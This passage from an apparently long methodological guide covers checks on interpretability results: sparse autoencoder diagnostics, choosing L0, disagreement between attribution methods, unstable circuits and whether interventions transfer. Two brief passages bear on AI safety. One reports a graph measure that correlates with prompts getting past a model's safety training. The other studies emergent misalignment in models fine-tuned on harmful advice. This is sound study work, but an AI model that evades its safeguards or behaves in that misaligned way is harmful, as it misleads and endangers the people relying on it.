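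|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 6% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 48 | 7% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 3 | 97% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 62 | 8% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 75 | 9% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 74 | 61% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 96 | 9% | 0.998 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 1,900 | 0% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Layer 2 has collapsed. Its reconstruction is poor, and a model is unlikely to have so little activity in one layer and so much in the layers on either side. The analyst should retrain layer 2 once with a new seed and once with a lower sparsity penalty to see whether the seed or the penalty caused the collapse. Until then, any path through layer 2 is unreliable.

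Layer 5 reconstructs about as well as layer 4, but with only 6,400 live features. It has probably lost some rare features. Dead features can also affect stability scores, so layer 5's score shouldn't be compared with those of neighbouring layers.

Layer 6 has high explained variance but poor loss recovered, probably because a few very large activations dominate the variance. Recomputing explained variance without the first position would test this.

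In layer 7, the average feature is active at 12% of positions. With that many active features, good reconstruction is easy and is weak evidence that any of them is meaningful. The analyst should compare the size of this layer's outputs with those of other layers before concluding that the model itself becomes less sparse there.

Layers 0, 1, 3 and 4 show no sign of a fault. Their features could still be wrong, since explained variance can be high even when an SAE has recovered few of the true features.

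The cut-offs in this diagnosis are judgements, since no theory establishes that 10% dead features is acceptable and 60% is not. Some unexplained error may also remain however wide the SAE is. Shi and colleagues cite a fit for one layer of Gemma 2 9B in which the unexplained share is 0.186 + 2.708*n*^(−0.317), where *n* is the number of features. Going from 16,384 to 131,072 features would lower that share only from 31% to 25%. An abrupt difference from neighbouring layers, or from another run of the same layer, is better evidence of a fault than any fixed threshold.

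### Finding the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a higher or lower L0 learns features that mix several concepts. Researchers usually treat L0 instead as a trade-off between fewer active features to interpret and better reconstruction.

One of their calculations shows why a low L0 does this. Suppose a true feature A is active alone at 40% of positions, A and another feature B are active together at another 40%, and neither is active at the rest. Both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, but the SAE can use only one feature at a time. If its feature points along A, the reconstruction is perfect when A is alone but misses B when both are active, for an average squared error of 0.4. If the feature instead points along 0.6A + 0.4B, the error is 0.31 when A is alone and 0.08 when both are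 active, for an average of 0.15. Training minimises error, so it favours the mixture.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with known features. In a small example, five true features were each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One was correlated with the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The SAE's features for the other four each picked up part of the correlated one, with a negative sign when the correlation was negative. In a language model, a negative correlation could put a trace of "not Harry Potter" into a feature for French poetry.

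A larger example had 50 true features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50. An SAE with an L0 of 5 learned only mixtures of features, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features under the same limit. Someone choosing between the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore have rejected the correct features.

The researchers also proved that, for a simplified SAE, the correct features are not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. The proof leaves out the bias terms that real SAEs have and implies that even uncorrelated features mix. Uncorrelated features did not mix in the experiments, probably because a bias can absorb a feature's average contribution, so the experiments are a better guide to which features will mix.

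A high L0 causes a different problem, a form of non-identifiability. When an SAE can use more features than it needs, many wrong sets of features reconstruct the data as well as the right one. For example, A equals ½(A + B) + ½(A − B), so two mixed features can replace one pure one without any error. A high L0 was less harmful than a low one in the 50-feature example, where an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many features correctly. It was also easier to correct during training, so an analyst who is unsure of the right L0 should start too high. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11 ended with the correct features, while those whose L0 started at 2 and was raised never fully recovered.

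Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs only the SAE's feature directions *d*ᵢ:

*c*_dec = average of |cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ)| over all pairs of different features

If two perpendicular features both absorb some of a third, their directions become slightly more similar. When the third makes up a component of length 0.3 in each, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.09. Mixing should therefore raise *c*_dec, which should be lowest near the correct L0.

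To use the measure, the analyst trains SAEs with a range of L0 values and plots *c*_dec for each. In the 50-feature example, *c*_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near 11 when the researchers represented the 50 features in 40 dimensions, so that they overlapped. With an SAE of only 25 features, the minimum moved to about 7.6, which is the average number active among the 25 most frequent true features. The correct L0 therefore depends on the width of the SAE as well as on the model.

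The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and compared *c*_dec with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. For Llama, *c*_dec had a clear minimum. For Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 but rose steeply at low L0. In both models, probing worked best at the "elbow" just before that rise, at an L0 of around 200. Most of the open SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, although these vary in model and width.

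Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one, and they recommend using it alongside other evidence. There may be no single best value, because some features can be active too often while others in the same SAE are active too rarely. They suspect this happened in Gemma at an L0 of 750. Shi and colleagues cite tests on synthetic data in which the L0 that gave the most accurate directions differed from the one that gave the most accurate activity.

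The evidence from language models is also weaker than that from artificial data, because sparse probing is a proxy. SAEs with frozen random decoders came close to trained ones on a similar test. They would do well on *c*_dec too, because the average absolute cosine between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would be only about 0.017. So *c*_dec can show that features overlap suspiciously, but a low value doesn't show that the SAE learned anything.

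### Whether the statistics predict failure

Reconstruction error is at least precise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tracked SAE metrics over training and found that no other metric separated different SAEs as clearly and steadily as mean squared error. Across five runs of each evaluation on one SAE, some sparse probing scores varied by 0.3% or less, but one measure of how well features isolate concepts varied by 16–39% in some settings.

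Explained variance can be measured precisely and still be a poor guide to what matters in the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split the vector for a concept into a small component, chosen using directions that affect which words the model produces, and a remainder. The small component had 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A reconstruction could lose the small component and still explain over 90% of the variance, but the experiment didn't test whether SAEs do lose it.

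A layer's average can also hide errors on the prompts an analyst cares about. In another study the survey covers, a linear regression on the activations predicted 70–95% of the variation in an SAE's squared error, and larger SAEs had high error on largely the same tokens as smaller ones. Analysts should measure the error on the prompts behind their claim as well as on general text.

Statistics of this kind carry information about what a model is doing. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) built attribution graphs for individual steps of written reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It then trained a classifier to detect wrong steps from each graph's statistics, including the number of active features in each layer. The scores below are the probability that the classifier ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than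 a random correct one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Graph statistics | Best method without graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| School maths problems | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The patterns that signalled an error differed a lot between tasks. These were errors by the model, not by the analysis. Because the classifier combined many statistics, the results don't show how much the layer counts contributed. They do show that a profile can change between two datasets because the model is behaving differently, even when nothing is wrong with the transcoders.

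Wagle and colleagues provide a more direct but much weaker test. Using graphs of layers 0–5, they found a correlation of 0.46 between one graph measure and whether a prompt got past the model's safety training. When they extended the graphs to layer 15, the correlation fell to 0.21. They attribute the drop to the poorly reconstructed layers, 3 and 5–10, but the original graphs already included layers 3 and 5. With only 30 prompts, a difference of this size could easily be chance. Retraining those layers and repeating the analysis would show whether the correlation returns.

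## Comparing different methods on the same model

Good layer statistics show that a method ran properly, but another method might still give a different answer. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reruns and comparisons between methods on a single scale, based on how similar the measurements are. They call agreement between very similar measurements reliability, and agreement between very different ones validity. Validity in this sense doesn't guarantee a correct result, because two very different methods can agree and both be wrong.

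Before comparing methods, an analyst should confirm that they estimate the same quantity. The analyst should also choose a measure of agreement, work out how much agreement to expect by chance, and list what the methods share.

### Whether the methods answer the same question

Suppose three attribution methods are applied to a model that computes 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, with the input *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 10. One of them, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two inputs. The reference here is an average input of (0, 9).

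| Method | Question it answers | Score for *x*₁ | Score for *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change with this input? | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | How much does this input add, compared with zero? | 3 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | How much does this input add, compared with the average? | 3 | 1 |

Gradient × input ranks *x*₂ first and the other two methods rank *x*₁ first, yet all three are correct. No experiment on the model could determine which ranking is right, because all three are consistent with the same model behavior.

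Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices of this sort. They list five: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to use, which path to follow from that input, which nearby inputs to sample, and what quantity to conserve when passing credit back through the layers. They conclude that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed.

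When two methods disagree, the analyst should first check whether they are meant to estimate the same quantity. If they are, the disagreement may reflect an error, since many methods are approximations. The analyst should run both again with the same prompts, reference input and output measure. If the results still disagree, at least one of the methods is inaccurate.

### Measuring agreement against chance

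Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

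Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The table adds the average score that two random rankings of *n* features, with random signs, would get when the analyst compares their top *k*.

| Measure | What it counts | Chance level | Top 5 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* that both methods list | *k*/*n* | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Those at the same rank in both | 1/*n* | 0.14 |
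| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign in both | *k*/2*n* | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same rank and sign | 1/2*n* | 0.07 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both put in the same order | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two full rankings | 0 | 0 |

The last column fits one of their datasets, COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants. Any two lists of five from seven must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. On news articles, they compared the top 11 of about 44 words, where the chance level is 0.25. Gradient and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61 on the articles, well above chance. The same score on COMPAS would be below chance. One way to put such scores on a common scale is (observed − chance)/(1 − chance), which gives 0.48 for the news articles.

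For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of six attribution methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input consistently agreed with integrated gradients. Methods from different groups consistently disagreed. We would expect this from the linear example, since gradient and SmoothGrad measure rates of change while the other two measure contributions relative to a reference. Some of the disagreement therefore probably arises because the methods measure different things.

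Practitioners had no settled way to resolve disagreements between methods. In 86% of responses to one survey, they described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

*Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) applied five attribution methods to three models that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373. For the 20 positions each method ranked as most important, the highest average Jaccard index was 0.494, between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Two lists of 20 with that index share about 13 positions, although the paper describes this as agreement on fewer than half. All the other pairs of methods had less overlap.

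The same paper reviewed 3,575 genomics studies and found that 86% used only one interpretability method, so most could not have shown whether methods disagreed. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three methods of different kinds and stopping if they strongly disagree. This is a sensible default if the analyst first checks that the methods measure the same thing.

### Agreeing on one thing and separating others

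The pair that agreed best on DNA was also a weak test because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, one version of DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients as the steps between inputs shrink. Other methods share less obvious things, such as prompts, a reference input, a gradient approximation, a trained SAE or a piece of code. Two methods that share any of these will agree more than random rankings do, even when both are wrong. Their agreement on a network with random weights, as in other null controls, is a better baseline than random rankings.

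Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix is a way to look for shared influences using only the real measurements. It requires at least two methods and two things to measure. In the invented example below, an analyst uses a probe and activation patching to score every attention head and MLP for its role in two unrelated behaviours, refusing requests and writing French. The entries are correlations across components, and those in brackets compare two runs of the same analysis.

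| | Probe, refusal | Probe, French | Patching, refusal | Patching, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, refusal | (0.90) | | | |
| Probe, French | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Patching, refusal | 0.56 | 0.50 | (0.85) | |
| Patching, French | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | (0.86) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Different methods should agree about the same behaviour. They do, at 0.56 and 0.54.
2. That agreement should exceed the correlation between different methods applied to different behaviours. It barely does, since that correlation is 0.50.
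3. It should also exceed the correlation between different behaviours measured by the same method. It doesn't, because those are 0.70 and 0.62.
4. The behaviours should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the analyst uses. Testing this takes at least three behaviours.

Reported alone, the 0.56 correlation makes the refusal scores look better supported than they are, because patching scores for French predict probe scores for refusal almost as well, at 0.50. If the two behaviours are unrelated, both methods must be responding to something else, perhaps the size of each component's output. Assuming the influences add up, only 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06 of the correlation is specific to refusal.

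Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study that assessed schoolchildren's characters through ratings by their classmates and through a word-association test. The ratings were repeatable, with reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.89. Rated courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with rated honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the test. The test's measure of courtesy correlated slightly more with rated honesty, at 0.14, than with rated courtesy.

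The choice of second behaviour determines what the comparison tests. An unrelated behaviour, such as writing French, shows what the methods have in common, while a closely related one tests whether the analyst has identified the right behaviour. For refusal, apologising is the obvious related behaviour, but a high correlation would be harder to interpret because a model may really use the same components for both.

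### Equally faithful circuits with different edges

Circuit searches are an especially clear example of disagreement. Méloux and colleagues varied the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the Greater-Than year-range task. The error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Each circuit is compared with the 28-edge circuit in the first row, and the number of shared edges can be calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

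| Gradients averaged over | Scores combined by | Replacement activations | Edges | Error | Shared edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sum | Mean | 28 | 0.19 | 28 | 1.000 |
| Inputs | Sum | From corrupted input | 16 | 0.20 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Inputs | Median | From corrupted input | 10 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.086 |
| Activations | Sum | From corrupted input | 17 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.098 |

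The first and third circuits have almost the same error but share only three edges. Three is still far more than expected by chance. This model has about 387,000 possible edges, counted by the rule that gives GPT-2 small 32,491, so random circuits of these sizes would almost never share even one.

The 16-edge circuit lies entirely inside the 28-edge circuit, although their Jaccard index is only 0.571. The 10-edge circuit shares three edges with the 28-edge circuit, so it can share at most three with the 16-edge circuit. The searches that produced the two smaller circuits differed only in whether they used the sum or the median, so this choice changed at least seven of the ten edges. The sum and the median are different estimands. An edge that has a large effect on a third of inputs and none on the rest can have a large sum, but its median is zero.

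When two methods find equally faithful circuits with different edges, one possible explanation is that the model contains redundant pathways, as the two-node network does. To test this, the analyst can disable the two circuits in the intact model, first separately and then together. If disabling both does far more damage than the separate effects would suggest, the pathways probably back each other up.

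The circuits may also succeed on different inputs. With errors of 0.19 and 0.20, both could match the full model on anywhere from 61% to about 80% of inputs. Comparing their mistakes input by input would show the actual percentage.

A third possibility is that the test is too easy. Across all seven settings in the comparison, five circuits with 10 to 23 edges had an error of 0.20. On the short-story task, five circuits with 3 to 12 edges all had an error of 0.69. When such different circuits score the same, their edges may contribute very little to the score. The analyst should measure the error of an empty circuit, and of random circuits of the same size, before calling any of the original circuits faithful.

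Whichever explanation is right, the analyst can't use the error to choose between the circuits, so presenting one of them as *the* mechanism would be a mistake. Méloux and colleagues add that such instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because some of it may come from limited data or poor approximations.

As with reruns, agreement between the circuits wouldn't have shown that they were correct. On the verb task, the other six circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.53 to 0.96 with the reference circuit, but all seven disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of inputs.

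### Transcoders compared with neurons

Very different methods can also be compared if they describe the same part of a model. Researchers adopted SAEs and transcoders as an alternative to interpreting single neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons.

An MLP neuron has input weights that determine when it is active and an output direction that it adds to the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely matched the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, which is far above chance.

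One study examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 5.9% to 37.1% of all features, a share that rose with model size, but they accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of activations.

Neuron features also did better on other checks. When the researchers trained two transcoders of about 32,000 features with different seeds, 94% of neuron features reappeared, compared with about 9% of the rest. The transcoder's Jacobian, which records how each output responds to a small change in each input, had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the other features reached about 0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of neuron features involved in arithmetic reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

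This is good evidence that neuron features correspond to real parts of the MLP. It is weaker evidence that neurons are the right units for explaining a model, because the two analyses are not independent. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' output directions, and a transcoder is trained to imitate that output, so it can do well by copying neurons. Initializing the encoder with neuron directions raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 from 11% to 92%, so an analyst who started there could not cite the match as a discovery.

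The remaining features are harder to judge. The paper describes neuron features as the only ones that recur across seeds, but in its own figures for a million features, only 10,500 of the 22,000 that reappeared in the second run were neuron features.

Transcoders also found things that neurons did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. In the text that activated them most, the chosen features responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neurons almost never did. The neurons' average detection score of 0.988 out of 1 therefore overstated their agreement with the transcoder. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases or the transcoder has merely learned them.

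Other researchers have begun to read neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary of press coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026).

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of what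 activates this neuron doesn't mention John. Both descriptions could be right, because one covers the neuron's effect on the output and the other covers what activates it.

A neuron could have one role in legal documents and another in recipes without ever contributing both concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure therefore doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, and it is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

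How sparse a model looks also depends on whether we measure the share of neurons it needs or the number. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse and predictable. They kept only the most active neurons in one model and found that its predictions became only slightly worse. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser by share, but an analyst has many more neurons to read.

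These studies support one another less than you might expect from their number. Cammarata is one of Tigges's co-authors, and Tigges and colleagues, like Shabalin and Piotrowski, concentrate on a neuron's strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over the whole range. Studies that look only at the strongest activations would miss that difference, even if they agreed with one another.

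### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Agreement can also rise because someone has optimised for it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained small networks on tables of data with two goals, accurate predictions and similar attributions from gradient and integrated gradients:

loss = (1 − *λ*) × prediction error + *λ* × disagreement between the attributions

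On a dataset of Californian house prices, with *λ* at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96% on unseen data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, was close to the chance level of 50% at first and rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%, still above the linear model's 81.5%.

The training changed the network and left the attribution methods alone, so the new agreement isn't necessarily false. Different methods can legitimately give the same ranking if the gradient is nearly the same everywhere between the reference and the input, and the networks did become closer to linear. But linearity is not the whole explanation, because agreement hardly improved when the researchers made networks more linear by penalising large weights instead.

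The network may instead have learned to produce matching but uninformative attributions. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for this by adding as many random features as there were original ones, then counting how often a method's top five included at least one random feature. With random rankings, this would happen more than 98% of the time.

| Dataset and method | Ordinary training | Consensus training |
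|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, SmoothGrad | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| Electricity, LIME | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| House prices, LIME | 22.6% | 21.2% |
| House prices, SHAP | 8.7% | 20.4% |

The researchers rejected the idea that the consensus was trivial. Most of their results support this, since the rate fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset and method. However, all five increases were on the house-price data, where the rate rose for every method except LIME and accuracy fell more than on any other dataset. Four of the increases were small, but the larger one for SHAP, another widely used attribution method, suggests consensus training can make some explanations worse.

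Passing the test shows only that a method can usually tell useful features from random ones. Two methods could both pass and still rank the useful features in the same wrong order. A method could even pass without examining the network, by measuring how each feature relates to the correct answers in the data.

An analyst can't avoid the problem by checking agreement with methods that the training didn't use either, because SmoothGrad and LIME also came to agree more. A more direct test is to change the real features one at a time and see whether the network's output changes as the shared ranking predicts.

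## Testing whether interventions transfer

A description can fit every ordinary run of a model and still be wrong about what happens when someone changes the model. Suppose a model stores the same number in two places, and its output depends only on the second copy. A probe on the first copy predicts the output perfectly, but changing that copy does not change the output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use this example and prove more generally that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they never varied during ordinary runs, those runs don't determine the size or even the sign of its effect without strong assumptions about the model. A correct prediction about an intervention is therefore better evidence than a good description of ordinary runs.

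### Discovery scores and intervention effects

Researchers often find SAE features by looking for activity that accompanies a behaviour, then change those features to alter the behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested whether the first step predicts the second, using GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature they computed a probe's slope, which measures how the answer's log-probability varies with the feature across prompts. They also computed the effect implied by the model's own gradient:

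predicted effect = average over prompts of (change to the activations) · (gradient of the output)

In the median case, the gradient implied an effect only 2.8–4.6% as large as the slope did. When the researchers removed single features, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of the cases that had any effect, while the slope did so in 17–35%. The slope's figure is so low partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and many features were never active at the last token position, the only one the probe read.

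The gradient also predicted the effects of very small steering steps almost exactly, as any derivative should, so larger steps are a better test. When the step was as large as the feature's maximum activation, the gradient still predicted the sign of the effect correctly for nearly all features. At five times that size, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

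The choice of score also affects which feature an analyst would pick. Choosing by gradient found the feature with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 groups of candidates, compared with 3 for the discovery score and 1 for the slope. Discovery scores are useful for shortlisting candidates, but gradients or actual interventions are better for making the final choice.

Another shortcut is to assume that one feature drives another if their decoder directions are similar. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested 262,735 combinations of an earlier feature, an MLP feature and a later feature in Pythia-160M. They removed the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the later feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

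The researchers found 38,125 strong effects. In 88.0% of these, neither the earlier feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later one. Strong effects were still more common when similarity was high, occurring in 70.2% of combinations with a closely aligned MLP feature, compared with 14.5% overall. In Gemma 3 4B, similarity missed 53.6% of strong effects, but the researchers tested only the 30,000 top-ranked combinations there. Both experiments measured effects on SAE features, not on the model's output.

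### The ladder of transfer

An analyst can test a prediction progressively further from the setting in which they found it.

| Where to test | What to hold fixed | Control | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model instead of the surrogate | Prompt, target and size of the change | A prediction of no change; random features from the same layers | The finding holds only inside the surrogate |
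| New prompts | Components, strength and output measure | Random components from the same layers; an unrelated task | The finding depends on the wording, or the model has another route |
| Another seed or dictionary | Model, layer and prompts | Equally sparse random combinations of the new features | The feature is peculiar to one dictionary, or the new one splits it up |
| Another fine-tune | Base model, component locations and prompts | A harmless fine-tune; random components from the same layers | Training changed the mechanism, or the surrogate no longer fits |
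| Another model | Behaviour, prompts and relative strength | A random vector of equal length, sent through the same map | The models work differently, or the map between them is poor |

The analyst should test a prediction in the original model before testing it in a second one. If the prediction fails in the original, its failure in the second is little evidence about whether the two models work alike. The analyst should also write down the intervention, its strength and the expected effect before running each test.

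Controls are necessary because a large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output. SAEs with frozen random parts came close to trained ones on some tests of causal editing. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a good control for sets of features, which draws the same number of features from each layer but from outside every group that the analyst has labelled. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a steering vector with several others of the same length, including a random one and one from another task.

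### From the surrogate to the original model

*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of circuits in an image generator, points out that a test run inside the surrogate agrees with the graph by definition, because the graph came from the surrogate. The study therefore ablated features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, gives an example of a prediction that improves inside the surrogate and gets worse in the model. The example concerns TopK SAEs, which score every feature and keep only the *k* highest. Suppose *k* is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so the third is inactive. An intervention in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2 and raises the third by 0.1. The third feature overtakes the second, so its strength jumps from 0 to 3.0 while the second's drops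 from 3.0 to 0.

An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second strength will fall by 0.2 and the third will stay at 0. Its error is 97% as large as the true change, barely better than predicting no change. Li's *margin graph* adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects again, which gives the right answer here. A feature's margin is how far its score must move before it enters or leaves the selection.

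Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer selected in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in feature strengths. On layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, selecting the features again after the intervention cut the median error from 0.739 for the ordinary graph to 0.121, where predicting no change scores 1. The ordinary graph's error was only 0.075 with an SAE that keeps every positive score, so the larger error is largely due to the TopK rule.

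When Li removed all 16 active features at once, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly higher than the ordinary graph's 0.631. Rerunning the model gives the exact answer, and for 48 interventions on a GPU it took less than a third as long as using the margin graph.

Li then wrote each graph's predicted strengths back into the model and measured the effect on subject–verb agreement. Over 4,893 interventions, the margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph. Always predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237, so the margin graph did worse than that baseline even though it was much better at predicting features.

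In the three-feature example, the swap makes the decoded activation lose one direction and gain another, both at nearly full strength, although the scores have barely moved. In the real model, the SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess change. Li's test kept that error at its original value, so even perfectly predicted feature strengths would give the wrong activation.

The same problem gets worse over longer paths. When Li decoded the predicted strengths at a middle layer and continued to the next, the error was 0.884 for the ordinary graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. A derivative taken through both layers of the model, without decoding in between, had an error of 0.053.

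Li ran the output test on one task and one pair of SAEs, so the ordinary graph may not always do better. But accuracy about features is clearly separate from accuracy about the model. Agreement inside the surrogate may not carry over to the model, so an analyst who makes a claim about the model has to measure the model's output.

### New prompts and new dictionaries

When testing on new prompts, the analyst should keep the same components and intervention strength. Choosing them again for each dataset would test the search procedure instead of the finding. Testing on an unrelated task also helps, because components that matter for every task will also matter on the new prompts.

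In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs shared most of their components across tasks, whether or not the tasks were related. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent within each task.

When the dictionary changes but the model stays the same, a finding can transfer only if the new features can express it. Li trained SAEs with six seeds and wrote each feature from one seed as a combination of a few features from another. Measured by squared weights, these combinations reproduced 85% of the first seed's graph when the second seed's graph kept all its features, and 47% when it kept only its active features.

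Most of the missing part was on features just below the cut-off. Restoring the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. The combinations also scored 0.57 on the whole graph, compared with 0.22 for one-to-one matching, and they beat equally sparse random combinations for every pair of seeds.

If a link in a graph seems to disappear with a new seed, the analyst should also look for it among the features that narrowly missed selection. Li compared graph weights but did not test whether interventions from one seed had the same effects when rebuilt from another seed's features.

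Rules for choosing good interventions may not transfer either. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) found that easily computed statistics of a feature can predict the side effects of steering it, but that the useful statistics depend on the model and dictionary.

### Another fine-tune

A failure after fine-tuning may come from the surrogate. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact in a model's weights and kept using the old transcoder. The replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about that fact but hardly moved on neighbouring prompts. Training the transcoder further on general text did not restore the score. Analysts should therefore check the surrogate's error on the affected prompts before concluding that the mechanism has changed.

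Researchers can avoid the surrogate by working with attention heads directly. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports advice.

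For each copy, they calculated the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned responses. They then inserted each head's output into the original model and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the model's activations in that direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. If each top five were random, the expected number of heads in all three would be about 0.001.

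But randomly chosen heads are a weak baseline, because the copies share a base model and some heads may rank highly for almost any fine-tune, as Li and Subramani's overlapping circuits suggest. Ranking the heads of a harmless fine-tune in the same way would have been a better comparison.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model. They compared this with replacing ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the top five. A language model judged the responses.

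| Misaligned responses | Medical | Finance | Sports |
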